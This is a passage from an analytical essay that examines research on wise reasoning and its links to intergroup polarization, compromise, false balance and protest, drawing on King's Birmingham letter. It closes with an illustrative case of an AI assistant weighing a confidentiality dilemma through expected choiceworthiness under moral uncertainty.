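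| 4 | Supreme Court ruling on same-sex marriage, USA, 2015 | 144 Christians or conservatives; 99 LGBTQ people or liberals | 7.6; 6.4 |
| 5 | Christians and sexual minorities, Canada, 2015 | 166 Christian heterosexuals; 142 lesbian, gay or bisexual people | 7.5; 9.3 |

The first two studies used ratings of warmth and trust instead and found similar results. Non-protesters in Hong Kong who reasoned more wisely thought better of the protesters, and among Americans who identified strongly with the Baltimore protesters, those who reasoned more wisely thought better of the police. In the three thermometer studies, wise reasoning was linked to more warmth towards opponents but had no detectable link with warmth towards the ingroup.

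Brienza, Kung and Chao pooled all the studies except the Baltimore one, where people differed in how strongly they identified with the protesters instead of belonging to separate groups. Wise reasoning correlated with positive feelings towards the outgroup at .21 (95% CI .15 to .27), which means it accounted for about 4% of the variation in those feelings. The paper gives the pooled sample as 1,218, but the groups in those four studies add up to 924. Using the smaller number would hardly change the interval. The correlation didn't vary detectably between conflicts, which is unusual in this field and is the research's best feature.

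They also estimated polarization at two levels of wise reasoning. People one standard deviation below the average rated the outgroup well below the ingroup (d = −1.24). For people one standard deviation above the average, the gap was about half as large (d = −0.67), a significant difference between the two levels (p = .001). The paper describes the less wise reasoners as significantly polarized and the wiser ones as not, because the second estimate was not significant (p = .080). That makes the wiser reasoners sound more impartial than they were. A difference of 0.67 is larger than psychologists' conventional "medium" effect, and it was not significant because the gap varied so much between conflicts. In the American study of same-sex marriage, for instance, even the LGBTQ and liberal participants who reasoned most wisely strongly preferred their own side.

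None of this shows that wise reasoning caused the warmth. Someone who likes her Christian brother-in-law may find it easier to rate Christians warmly and to think about their side of an argument. The measures also overlap. One SWIS item is whether people "thought about the things both parties might have in common", and a person who already feels some goodwill towards the other party is more likely to have done that.

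### When perspective-taking favours one side

The Canadian study tested whether one component of wise reasoning would work as well as all of them together. Participants also completed general questionnaires on perspective-taking, empathic concern (feeling for people in trouble) and the need for definite answers.

Christian heterosexuals who scored higher on perspective-taking felt warmer towards gay people (p = .047) but no warmer towards other Christians, so they were less polarized. In the lesbian, gay and bisexual minority, participants who scored higher felt warmer only towards their own group (p = .001), so the gap in their warmth towards the two groups was wider.

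In both cases the perspective-takers felt warmer towards gay people, who were the outgroup for the Christians and the ingroup for the minority, so the results don't contradict each other. Perhaps people who readily take others' perspectives sympathise with whichever side they think has suffered more. They can also take the perspectives of their own group, as when a gay student imagines how other gay people have felt. Wise reasoning was instead associated with warmth towards gay people among the Christians and towards Christians among the minority, even after Brienza, Kung and Chao controlled for the other three measures.

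They conclude that wise reasoning has an effect that perspective-taking alone doesn't. That may be right, but the comparison gave wise reasoning an advantage. The SWIS asked about this particular conflict, while the perspective-taking questionnaire was general, so people could answer it with their friends in mind. The SWIS has its own items on others' perspectives, and a fairer test would compare those items with the full scale.

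Empathy didn't narrow the gap in warmth between ingroup and outgroup for either group. Christians who scored higher on empathic concern felt warmer towards both gay people and Christians. In the minority group, those who scored higher showed only a weak tendency to feel warmer towards their ingroup (p = .055).

### Two experiments with a written exercise

Brienza, Kung and Chao ran two online experiments to test whether wise reasoning affects feelings. The sixth study, in 2018, was about immigrants and involved 776 white British and American citizens. The researchers randomly assigned 363 participants to read a news article with four questions in mind and then answer them in writing. A participant named Chris would consider how Chris's perspective might differ from other people's, how Chris thought the situation might change, what was uncertain for Chris, and how people could work towards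 arrangements that would make everyone happy. The other 413 did not do this exercise.

People who did the exercise scored higher on the SWIS afterwards (3.52 vs. 3.18). Some of that difference was almost guaranteed, because the exercise called for the same reasoning that the SWIS measures. They were also less polarized (p = .030), though the exercise accounted for less than 1% of the variation in polarization.

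Neither rating changed significantly on its own. From the published confidence intervals, people who did the exercise rated immigrants about 2.5 points higher (p = .126) and their fellow citizens about 1.5 points lower (p = .204), which narrowed the gap by roughly 4 points. The gap can change significantly even when neither rating does, because it combines both shifts and because subtracting one rating from the other cancels out some people's tendency to rate every group high or low. The result is therefore legitimate, but more than a third of the apparent reduction came from cooler feelings towards fellow citizens, and it's uncertain whether the exercise made anyone like immigrants more.

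The researchers then asked participants whether they would meet people with very different opinions on immigration, and how far they supported hostile policies such as keeping immigrants out of shared schools and hospitals. Participants could also leave an email address to hear about volunteering, and donate some of a 50-cent (or 50-pence) bonus to a charity for new immigrants. The exercise had no robust direct effect on any of these. The closest to one was that people who had done the exercise were slightly *less* likely to ask about volunteering.

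### Why an indirect effect isn't enough

Brienza, Kung and Chao did report indirect effects. People who did the exercise were less polarized, and less polarized people were more likely to donate, gave more and supported hostile policies less. A mediation analysis multiplies these two links to estimate how much the exercise changed outcomes such as donations through polarization. The estimates were significant for donations and policies. They were significant for volunteering and willingness to meet opponents only when the researchers left out their controls for country and political orientation.

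As in the public goods experiment with the banners, only the first link comes from random assignment. Imagine a gym gives half its members, chosen at random, an extra pair of running shoes. Members who own more pairs also run further, because keen runners buy more shoes. By multiplying these two links, an analyst could credit the gift with extra miles even if everybody ran only as far as before. To find out whether the gift worked, the gym has to compare how far the two halves ran.

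Similarly, people who have long sympathised with immigrants will have lower polarization scores and donate more. But a writing exercise that lowers someone's score by 4 points may not make them donate more. The direct comparison of donations showed no clear difference, and Andor and colleagues' observer prompt didn't raise donations either.

### The preregistered test during the pandemic

The seventh study was more rigorous. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and added a group who wrote about something else, to check whether any kind of reflection reduces polarization. They ran the study in the United States in 2020, when hostility towards Chinese and other Asian people was rising. After exclusions, the sample was 791 white Americans.

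A computer program showed all participants a news article. The 238 people in the exercise group then wrote about which parties were involved in the situation, the different perspectives on it, how it might change, what was uncertain, and how the parties could work together for everyone's benefit. Another 271 gave their own stance and three reasons for it, and 282 wrote nothing. Everyone rated an ingroup (Americans and white people) and an outgroup (Chinese citizens and Asian people in the United States).

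| Group | Ingroup | Outgroup | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise-reasoning exercise | 69.5 | 66.5 | 3.0 |
| Wrote about their own stance | 68.6 | 63.2 | 5.4 |
| Wrote nothing | 67.7 | 62.6 | 5.1 |
| Both comparison groups together | 68.1 | 62.9 | 5.2 |

The gap was 69.54 − 66.55 ≈ 3.0 points after the exercise and 68.12 − 62.91 ≈ 5.2 points without it. This difference of 2.2 points on a 100-point scale was not significant on a two-tailed test (p = .165) or on the one-tailed test that the researchers had planned (p = .083). The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of about −0.9 to 5.4 points, so the exercise may have had no effect on polarization or may have nearly eliminated it.

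The paper stresses that polarization was strong in the comparison groups (p < .001) and weaker after the exercise. But people who did the exercise still significantly preferred their own group (p = .020), and showing that the exercise reduced this preference requires testing whether its size differed between them and the comparison groups.

The exercise did make people warmer towards the outgroup, by 3.6 points (p = .011). They also rated the ingroup 1.4 points higher, so the gap shrank by less than 3.6 points, though the ingroup increase could easily be chance (p = .362). If the aim is for white Americans to think better of Asian people, this result is more encouraging than the one about immigrants, although it looks worse on a formal test of polarization.

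People who defended their own stance had almost the same gap as those who wrote nothing, so there's no sign that writing about the news reduces polarization by itself. There's also no sign that the exercise seemed effective only because defending a stance had made the other writers more polarized.

The results supported one preregistered prediction, that the exercise would weaken the link between conservatism and polarization (p = .029). More conservative participants felt colder towards the outgroup without the exercise, but not after it. They still felt considerably warmer towards the ingroup, so conservatives remained more polarized than liberals, although the exercise reduced the increase in polarization per point of conservatism by about a third.

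In an exploratory analysis of what participants wrote, people in the exercise group used "they" and "them" less than those who defended a stance, and this partly accounted for their lower polarization. Brienza, Kung and Chao suggest that the exercise discourages people from thinking of the outgroup as "them". A simpler explanation might be that people in the exercise group were asked to list the parties involved, so they had to name each party.

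If we combine the two experiments, weighting each by its precision, the exercise reduced polarization by about 3 points (95% CI roughly 0.6 to 5.4) and raised warmth towards the outgroup by about the same amount. This is reasonable evidence of a small, immediate effect. But both experiments came from one team, and the last question in each exercise is close to an instruction to wish everyone well.

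### Compared with other ways of reducing hostility

Many other short exercises make people dislike their opponents less. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues collected 252 ideas from researchers and campaigners and tested the 25 most promising on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans (*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, 2024). Twenty-three of the 25 significantly reduced animosity towards the other party. The average reduction on the thermometer was 5.0 points, which would reverse about eight years of the long-term rise in hostility. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 earlier studies and found a similar average of 5.4 points.

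Wise reasoning's 3 points of extra warmth are therefore somewhat below average, but the comparison is rough. White Americans in the pandemic study already rated the outgroup at 63 out of 100. In Voelkel and colleagues' study, animosity towards the other party averaged 68 out of 100, so there was much more hostility to reduce.

None of the 25 treatments trained people in wise reasoning as a whole, though a few resembled parts of it. One asked participants to imagine how they would have answered political questions if they had been born into different circumstances, and it reduced animosity by only 1.8 points. Another explained opponents' views through their experiences of suffering and reduced animosity by 2.1 points. The most effective treatment, a video in which pairs of British people with opposing politics got on well, reduced it by 10.5 points. An article telling participants that most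 Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of the fighting had the second-largest effect, at 10.2 points. Meeting likeable opponents, even on video, seems to reduce animosity more than analysing why they think as they do.

Alam and Gill (2024), in *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, had more success with an analytical approach. Participants read how one opponent's life had led to that person's views. They also read that unique experiences shape everyone's politics and that future experiences could change opponents' minds. This material covered two components of wise reasoning, considering others' perspectives and recognizing that things can change. Reading it reduced cold feelings in both parties. Democrats felt more compassion, while Republicans felt less anger, disgust and contempt but no more compassion.

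Conversation can have larger effects. In a British experiment, *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, people who talked with a supporter of another party became 1.2 points more sympathetic to that party's supporters on an 11-point scale (d = 0.43). The benefit was smaller when the two people disagreed, which is when wise reasoning should be most useful. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Americans from opposing parties described their perfect day to each other. Hostility fell by about as much as it had risen in two decades, although the conversations required no reasoning about politics.

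### How long the warmth lasts, and what it changes

The effect of the perfect-day conversations faded within three months. Two weeks after the megastudy, Voelkel and colleagues retested 10 of the treatments that had reduced animosity and found that 32% of the original effect remained. *Why Depolarization is Hard* found no substantial improvement from giving several treatments in one sitting or from "booster shots" over time.

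Brienza, Kung and Chao took their measurements immediately after the exercise. If its effect faded as fast as those in the megastudy, the 3 points of extra warmth would shrink to about 1 point after two weeks. The effect of wise reasoning might outlast that of a video, because people can apply the reasoning to later news stories. The month of third-person diaries weakly supports this, but those diaries were about people's own social lives. To test whether the effect lasts in politics, researchers would need to teach people to reason wisely about political issues, then test them on a new issue weeks later.

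The megastudy also provides the evidence on behaviour that the immigration experiment lacks. Participants received 50 cents to divide with a supporter of the other party. Without treatment they gave away an average of 17.6 cents, and the treatments raised this by an average of 2.2 cents. This result compares randomly assigned groups directly, so it doesn't depend on a mediation analysis. The size of the effect also suggests that Brienza, Kung and Chao's study, which found no direct effect on donations, may have been too small to detect one. If the standard deviation of donations was 18 cents, for example, an effect would have had to reach about 2.5 cents to be significant with 776 participants, so their result is weak evidence that there is no effect.

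Generosity towards one opponent doesn't necessarily carry over to political behaviour. Across the 25 treatments, effects on animosity were only weakly related to effects on support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election (r = .25), and unrelated to effects on support for political violence (r = −.02). The "exhausted majority" article greatly reduced animosity but slightly increased support for undemocratic practices. Researchers and practitioners who forecast the results had expected much stronger relationships. Even if wise reasoning improves people's feelings about opponents, we can't assume that it makes them more committed to democracy.

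### Humility and the willingness to talk

The Iceland experiment suggested that humbler people might be more willing to talk to opponents. Larissa Knöchelmann and her colleagues tested this idea in Germany with far more participants. In their four experiments with 1,668 people, summarised in *Democracy needs Humility* (Knöchelmann, 2025), those who were humbler about political issues were less hostile to people on the other side of debates such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination.

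The team then compared five short trainings in intellectual humility. *Addressing Affective Polarization* (2024), the abstract of a talk about the project, reports a sample of 1,503. Only one training worked, a text that explained how humility helps political discussion. People who read it became more willing to admit gaps in their knowledge of political topics, but no more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them. This test was much larger than the one with 54 students. Its result counts against the idea that a small rise in humility is enough to bring opponents together, although reading a text is a different method from imagining life in Iceland.

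Other attempts to teach humility about politics have had mixed results. *Does Collaborative Dialogue Increase Intellectual Humility About Ethics and Politics?* studied 1,740 adolescents, some of whom took part in nearly an hour of cooperative discussion, and found no gain in humility on questionnaires, in behaviour or in their writing. *Perspectives Improves Polarization and Humility* reports small to medium improvements from an online course, but the course also teaches conflict skills, so the drop in hostility may not be due to humility. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D’Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in a randomized trial that nudges could make people's posts about contentious topics humbler, which would matter most if readers responded well to humble posts.

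There is good evidence that they might. In the German experiments, participants read diary entries or social media profiles by invented people such as "Alex", and wanted to find out more about those who came across as humble. *Using “Balanced Pragmatism” in Political Discussions Increases Cross-Partisan Respect* (Puryear and Gray, 2024) tested two other parts of wise reasoning: weighing several parties' interests and looking for a practical solution. Across eight preregistered studies with about 3,500 people, participants had more respect for politicians and ordinary opponents who argued this way. They were as willing to discuss politics with such opponents as with members of their own party.

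In these studies, the speaker reasoned wisely and the listener's feelings changed. Brienza, Kung and Chao measured only the reasoner's feelings, so they would have missed this benefit. If Curt told Ralph which objections to his own immigration policy worried him and how he would deal with them, Ralph might respect him more even if Curt felt no warmer towards Ralph's party. Puryear and Gray expected that Curt would need to say both things. They point out that people who only say they see both sides often seem to be trying to please everyone.

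## Whether wise reasoning is conflict avoidance or false balance

A critic could say that wise reasoning, too, is a way of trying to please everyone. The argument has three steps:

1. Measures of wise reasoning give people credit for seeking compromise.
2. Compromise is wrong when one side is right, or when one side is wronging the other.
3. So people with high scores may be appeasers, who give way when they should stand firm.

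The first step is true. Xu and colleagues had participants rate the usefulness of each of the 21 SWIS strategies from 1 to 5. Suppose two people rate 16 of the strategies at 4. One also gives 4 to the five items on compromise and resolution, and averages 4.00. The other, whose business partner has been stealing from her, gives those five items 1 and averages (16 × 4 + 5 × 1)/21 ≈ 3.29. The study's mean was 3.61, so she would score below average for wise reasoning because she judged, accurately, that compromise and resolution were not useful with a partner who steals.

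The second step is true of many compromises but not all, since people who are in the right sometimes have good reasons to settle. The third doesn't follow from the other two and would need evidence that high scorers seek compromise regardless of the merits of each side. They may seek it only in the ordinary quarrels where it works.

The argument also conflates two faults. Conflict avoidance is a failure to confront someone, while false balance is an error of judgment, treating two sides as equally well supported when they are not. If Ralph knows that Dawn has overcharged him but never mentions it, he is avoiding conflict without any false balance. A talk-show host who enjoys confrontation may still give a crank and an expert equal time, which is false balance without conflict avoidance.

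### Avoiding, yielding and compromising

*Leadership style, conflict management behavior, and self-regulation among Uzbek managers* describes a standard model in research on conflict at work that separates compromise from avoidance. The model classifies five ways of handling conflict by their assertiveness (pursuing one's own concerns) and cooperativeness (satisfying the other person's).

| Style | Assertiveness | Cooperativeness | Ralph and the headstone bill |
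|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | High | Low | Refuses to pay and tells Dawn to return the stone |
| Collaborating | High | High | Works out with Dawn what would satisfy them both |
| Compromising | Medium | Medium | Pays part of his share |
| Avoiding | Low | Low | Doesn't answer her calls |
| Accommodating | Low | High | Pays whatever she asks |

In this model, an appeaser uses the accommodating style, and compromise is separate from both accommodating and avoiding. The SWIS item about finding a way "to accommodate both of us" describes something close to collaboration, because "both" includes the respondent.

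But none of the scale's five facets covers assertiveness. Ralph could consider Dawn's point of view, doubt his own opinion and imagine what a neighbour would think, all without telling her that he objects to the bill. He would earn credit on most of the scale even though he had avoided the conflict. One hypothesis in the study of Uzbek managers blurs this distinction by grouping collaborating and accommodating together as "cooperative" styles, since a measure of cooperativeness alone doesn't separate people who solve a problem from people who give in.

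### Three disputes

Suppose Ralph remembers transferring $500 to Dawn towards the stone, and Dawn says he never did. Settling on $250 would match neither account, but it could be a fair way to share the risk if nobody could tell who was right. If the probability that Ralph paid is *p*, his expected credit is 500*p* dollars, or $250 when *p* is 0.5. But if neither his bank statements nor hers show a transfer, *p* might be 0.02 and the expected credit $10, so an even split would be false balance.

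Intellectual humility helps here as long as it responds to evidence. Ralph and Dawn should both check their memories against the statements, which then give only Ralph a reason to change his mind. Dawn may still let him off the $500 for the sake of a peaceful Christmas. If she goes on believing the statements, she is being generous or avoiding a row, but she hasn't misjudged the evidence.

Journalists have made this mistake on a larger scale. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. Just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it, although climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first view.

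In the next dispute, both sides agree on the facts. A town bars one ethnic group from voting in council elections. The excluded residents ask for one vote each, and the council offers them half a vote each. This is halfway between the two positions, but it leaves the residents unequal. The midpoint also depends on each side's opening demand. If the residents had demanded two votes each, the midpoint would have been one, so a mediator who always seeks the midpoint rewards whoever opens with the more extreme demand.

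Taking the council's perspective can still help the residents, who may learn that councillors fear losing their seats and work out which ones might change sides. That fear explains the offer without justifying it. Taking an outsider's viewpoint would help more, particularly if the outsider didn't know which group they would join, since few people would then choose a rule that might leave them with half a vote.

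In the original headstone quarrel, by contrast, Dawn wants an expensive stone and her brothers would accept a cheaper one. All three are decent people, nobody's rights are at stake, money is easy to divide, and no sibling has better evidence of what their parents would have wanted. Seeking a compromise is sensible, and a brother who refused on principle would be stubborn. The greater danger in this family is avoidance. Dawn raised the matter every year for six years, but nobody settled it, so there was no headstone and she finally acted alone.

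The charge of false balance therefore has most force in disputes about facts and rights, whereas avoidance can do harm in all three.

### King and the white moderate

In April 1963, the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. was in jail in Birmingham, Alabama, for taking part in a banned march against segregation. Eight white clergymen had published a statement that called the demonstrations "unwise and untimely" and urged Black residents to rely on negotiation and the courts. King replied in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" that he had almost concluded the white moderate was a greater obstacle to Black freedom than the Ku Klux Klan. He wrote that the moderate prefers "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to "a positive peace which is the presence of justice".

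Martin Luther King Jr. accused white moderates of avoiding conflict. They said they shared his goal but objected to his methods, so they weren't giving the two sides equal weight. They wanted the confrontation to stop. King answered that protesters don't create the tension but bring an existing conflict into the open, where people can deal with it.

The letter also shows how people can misuse the expectation of change, which, like compromise, is a component of wise reasoning. Expecting change is supposed to keep people from treating a bad situation as permanent. King quotes a white correspondent who was sure that Black Americans would eventually get equal rights but thought they were in too great a hurry. King replied that time is neutral and that change comes from people who work for it. A coder might have credited the correspondent with recognising change, although he used it as a reason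 to do nothing.

King supported negotiation. He lists four steps in a nonviolent campaign: collecting the facts, negotiating, preparing oneself, and only then taking direct action. In Birmingham, merchants had promised to remove humiliating racial signs from their stores, and Black leaders had called off demonstrations in return. Most of the signs stayed up, and the few that came down soon reappeared. The campaign then delayed its protests again because of a city election. King says the purpose of direct action is to force a community to negotiate when it has refused to.

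Much of the letter would probably score well for wise reasoning. King grants that the clergymen are sincere, answers their objections one by one, and considers how the situation looks to white moderates, to Black residents who have given up and to Black nationalists. At the end he asks the clergymen to forgive him if he has overstated the truth, and God to forgive him if he has been too patient with injustice. So he admits he could be wrong in either direction, but he thinks too much patience would be the worse mistake.

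The settlement that followed in May was a compromise that gave the stores up to 90 days to desegregate their lunch counters and other facilities. Some of King's allies thought he had accepted too little. He had bargained over the timetable, but the agreed end point was still desegregation. The half-vote offer, by contrast, makes inequality the end point. If the council had offered half a vote this year and a full vote next year, the residents would have had a harder decision.

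### What makes a compromise justified

Philosophers disagree about whether a moral disagreement is itself a reason to compromise. Simon May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, argues that it isn't, and that people should accept a political settlement they consider morally worse only for pragmatic reasons, such as avoiding an even worse one. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson (2012), in *The Spirit of Compromise*, are more favourable to compromise. They think democratic government depends on a willingness to adapt one's principles and on respect for opponents, and that politicians who treat every issue like an election campaign lose both.

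The dispute affects how to interpret a wise reasoning score. If May is right, the residents might accept half a vote as the most they can get this year, but should not think it any fairer because the council disagrees with them. A person who becomes less sure of a view after hearing the other side is instead correcting a belief. A single wise reasoning score combines humility, which concerns beliefs, with compromise, which concerns settlements, even though someone can be very humble and find, after checking, that there is nothing to concede.

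In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, Avishai Margalit (2010) defends many compromises that sacrifice some justice for peace, but holds that people must never agree to establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation. He calls such agreements rotten. The definition is deliberately narrow, and most bad compromises would not meet it. Giving some residents of an otherwise decent town half a vote might not amount to cruelty, though those residents could reasonably call it humiliating.

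Judging by these arguments and the three disputes, compromise is easier to justify when both sides have legitimate interests, when the thing in dispute can be divided without destroying its value, and when either side could refuse without fear. It is harder to justify when it harms someone who isn't part of the negotiation. If Ralph and Curt agreed to save money by leaving their mother's name off the stone, both might be satisfied, but Dawn would be right to object.

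### Replies that rest on definitions

Defenders of wise reasoning can reply that an appeaser isn't wise, because moral aspirations are half of the 2020 common wisdom model. Sternberg, the best-known theorist of balance, says more bluntly in Evidence-Based Wisdom's *Wisdom Profiles* that "someone cannot be wise without being ethical". In the same interview, he calls many Republican leaders cowards and amoral con artists, while his complaint about Democratic leaders is that their ideas are out of date. Whether or not that verdict is fair, he evidently doesn't think that balancing interests means criticising everyone equally.

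Another definition includes confrontation as well as giving way. Sternberg and Glück, in *Wisdom*, define wisdom as using one's knowledge and skills for a common good in order to adapt to, shape or select environments. Someone who gives way is adapting, a protester is trying to shape the environment, and a person who leaves a bad job or marriage is selecting a new one. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* similarly distinguishes reflective distance from both defending one's own position and withdrawing from disagreement.

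These replies work as accounts of what "wisdom" means, but a definition can't show that high scorers have the qualities it requires. The SWIS doesn't measure moral aspirations, so a high scorer may lack them. The aspirations can also conflict. A councillor could appeal to the balance of interests to support half a vote, while shared humanity seems to require a full vote. Pursuit of truth is the clearest protection against false balance, but a person can tick every item about compromise without showing any sign of pursuing truth.

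The claim that wisdom depends on context has the same limitation. If wisdom means using the right strategy in the right situation, then a foolish compromise isn't wise, whatever the person scored on a wisdom questionnaire. But as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science acknowledges, the field relies too heavily on questionnaires that don't assess whether a strategy such as intellectual humility fits the situation. These questionnaires therefore leave out the part of the definition that would answer the objection.

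*A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind* (Lees and Young, 2020), a commentary on the 2020 model, suggests that the definition may also need the ability to work out what other people think, want and intend. The accuracy of this ability is crucial to the question of appeasement. A negotiator who wrongly imagines that a bully is frightened and well-meaning has taken the bully's perspective, but the concessions that follow will probably fail. The SWIS credits people for trying to understand others but cannot measure whether they succeed.

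### Replies that rest on data

The best evidence that wise reasoners are not habitual appeasers comes from the studies that introduced the SWIS. People with higher scores balanced cooperation with protecting themselves, and adjusting to a situation with trying to change it. Habitual appeasers would be expected to mostly cooperate and adjust. The studies of couples described earlier also support this conclusion, since intellectually humble people reported both collaborating and compromising more, and collaboration is a high-assertiveness style. However, both findings concern typical conflicts, and neither shows what high scorers do when someone is exploiting them.

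The SWIS result is less helpful against the charge of false balance. The third kind of balance the researchers looked for was between blaming oneself and blaming the other party. Most people probably blame the other side too much, so a more even split will usually be an improvement. But when a drunk driver hits a parked car, the car's owner shouldn't divide the blame evenly, and a measure that equates balance with success would count that mistake as a success. Evidence that high scorers are balanced therefore can't show that their balance is justified, which is what the critic questions.

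Brienza and colleagues interpret wiser reasoners' approach to group conflict as "balanced—yet not indifferent", because these people were moderately positive about their opponents rather than weak, ambivalent or passive. Part of this interpretation is convincing, because wiser reasoners felt warmer towards the outgroup without feeling detectably cooler towards their own side. People who had stopped caring about a conflict would be more likely to give both groups lukewarm ratings.

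The claim about action has much less support. Brienza and colleagues cite donations to help minorities as an example of what wise reasoning can produce, but they found only an indirect effect on donations. Warm feelings are also weak evidence of whether a person will confront anyone, since someone may feel warmly towards police officers and still testify against one.

Brienza and colleagues call the difference in feelings "intergroup bias", so supporters of the Baltimore protesters counted as less biased if they thought better of the police. The label fits any supporters who condemned every officer for what a few had done. But others may have distrusted the police because of how officers had treated them. Their low ratings could have been accurate, and a feeling thermometer can't distinguish them from ratings based on prejudice.

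The researchers' exercise about immigration asked how people could reach arrangements that "make all parties happy". A later exercise, used during the pandemic, asked about arrangements that "protect and benefit all people". The later wording is better suited to conflicts about rights, although nobody has compared the two. In Birmingham, for example, no arrangement could have made both Black residents and committed segregationists happy, but desegregation could protect everyone.

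### Unequal power and protest

When one group has more power, a call for mutual understanding may disadvantage the weaker side. The stronger side can be understanding and keep what it has, while the weaker side may give up the anger that would have led it to protest. Brienza and colleagues note that perspective-taking can improve a dominant group's attitudes to a disadvantaged group, but not the disadvantaged group's attitudes to the dominant one. They cite *The Power of Being Heard* (Bruneau and Saxe, 2012), in which Palestinians' attitudes to Israelis improved more after they described their own difficulties to an Israeli who listened than after they took the Israeli's perspective.

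Goodwill can also mislead people. In an experiment in *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) let one group of students divide extra course credits between themselves and another group. Before the division, the groups talked about either what they had in common or their differences. Talking about common ground made the powerless students expect a fairer division, but the powerful students favoured their own group just as much as they did after talking about differences. Thinking about what both parties have in common is also one of the SWIS items.

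The effects may differ for advantaged people. Hässler, Ullrich and colleagues (2020), in *A Large-Scale Test of the Link Between Intergroup Contact and Support for Social Change*, surveyed 12,997 people in 69 countries. More and better contact with the other group generally went with more support for social change among advantaged groups and less among disadvantaged groups. In both, though, people with more contact were more willing to work together for change. These are correlations, but they suggest that warmer relations could make white moderates better allies and Black residents less determined protesters.

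None of this research measured wise reasoning, so it shows a risk rather than an effect. Brienza and colleagues had the right participants to test that risk, including Umbrella Movement protesters in Hong Kong and sexual minorities in two countries, but they measured feelings towards groups and not willingness to protest. Wise reasoning might calm the anger that moves people to act, or it might make protesters more effective by helping them predict how officials and onlookers will respond, as King tried to do. A useful study would teach wise reasoning to members of a disadvantaged group, then record whether they still signed petitions, attended meetings and asked for everything they were owed.

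Brienza and colleagues accept that wise reasoning could sometimes be unwise, and suggest immediate physical danger as an example. They also ask when it might be wise to feel negative about an outgroup, and when polarization might be useful. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that researchers are starting to study when features of wisdom harm the individual, society or both. Physical danger is an easier case than that of King's moderates, who had plenty of time to reflect, while someone running from an attacker has none.

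### Telling a wise refusal from a stubborn one

Refusing to compromise isn't evidence of being right. In *No Compromise*, Timothy Ryan (2017) found that people who saw a political issue in moral terms were more opposed to compromising on it and more inclined to punish politicians who did. That holds for people on both sides of an issue, and many segregationists were as sure of themselves as King was. A scale that dropped its compromise items would stop penalising those segregationists as well as King.

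A better scale would present everyone with the same disputes and vary the merits. In ten of them, both sides would have a reasonable case. In the other ten, the evidence or the rights would lie clearly with one side. Three imaginary respondents show what this would add:

| Respondent | Seeks compromise in even disputes | Seeks compromise in one-sided disputes | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
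| Appeaser | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 18 | 0 |
| Wise refuser | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Stubborn refuser | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 | 0 |

If researchers counted attempts at compromise, the appeaser would rank first. If they instead compared how many attempts each person made in the two kinds of dispute and scored the difference, the wise refuser would rank first and the other two would tie, since neither responds to the merits.

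The one-sided disputes should put respondents in the wrong half the time. Otherwise, a person who always thinks they are right would seem wise for refusing to compromise. When Ralph discovers that he never sent the $500, the wise response is to concede the point completely. Offering to split the difference would be as much a mistake for him as accepting the offer would be for Dawn.

Researchers would also need to ask respondents for their reasons. Someone who refuses wisely should be able to state the other side's case in terms that side would accept, name evidence that would change their own mind, and apply the same principle if the roles were reversed. A segregationist who wouldn't accept a back seat on the bus himself fails the last test. To detect avoidance, researchers using the scale would have to record whether respondents told the other person what they wanted, and preferably ask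 the other person as well.

Such a scale would partly reverse the shift Grossmann and Weststrate describe towards studying processes, because somebody has to decide in advance which disputes are one-sided. Bank statements can settle the $500 dispute, and almost everyone now agrees that segregated lunch counters were wrong, though a panel of white Alabama clergymen in 1963 might have judged that dispute evenly balanced. On abortion, any answer key would reflect its writer's politics. A scale could still test whether people on each side describe their opponents accurately and apply their own principles consistently, but it couldn't grade the refusal itself.

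## Wise reasoning and moral uncertainty as models of AI judgment

An AI system that handles people's money or messages will sometimes have to decide a moral question that has no agreed answer. Its designers could draw on two bodies of research. They could build it to reason wisely, as psychologists define the term, or to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, by giving each moral view a probability and choosing the option that does best on average.

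Suppose Ralph, Curt and Dawn have made peace and are saving for the headstone in a shared account that an AI assistant manages. Curt withdraws $800 to pay his rent. He tells the assistant that he'll return the money on Friday and asks it not to tell the others. The assistant could tell them immediately, keep quiet, or ask Curt to tell them himself.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or principle is right, and it can remain even when someone knows all the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the nets would do but not how much she owes to distant strangers.

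The three philosophers think Alice should handle this doubt as she would handle doubt about facts. Her credence in a theory is the probability she gives it. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to that theory. She multiplies the two for each theory and adds up the results:

expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum over all theories of (credence in the theory × choiceworthiness of the option on that theory)

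When she can calculate this total, she should choose the option for which it is highest.

One argument for treating moral and factual doubt alike is that people can't always tell them apart. Someone who wonders whether a chicken counts as a person may not know whether she is missing a fact about what chickens experience or a principle about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

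Each theory in the sum can be a single principle. Suppose the assistant gives a credence of 0.6 to the principle that people have a right to know at once what happens to their money, and 0.4 to the principle that one should keep a secret unless someone is in danger. The scores below are invented.

| Option | Right to know (0.6) | Confidentiality (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
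| Report now | 10 | −20 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Keep the confidence | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Ask Curt first | 7 | 6 | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6 |

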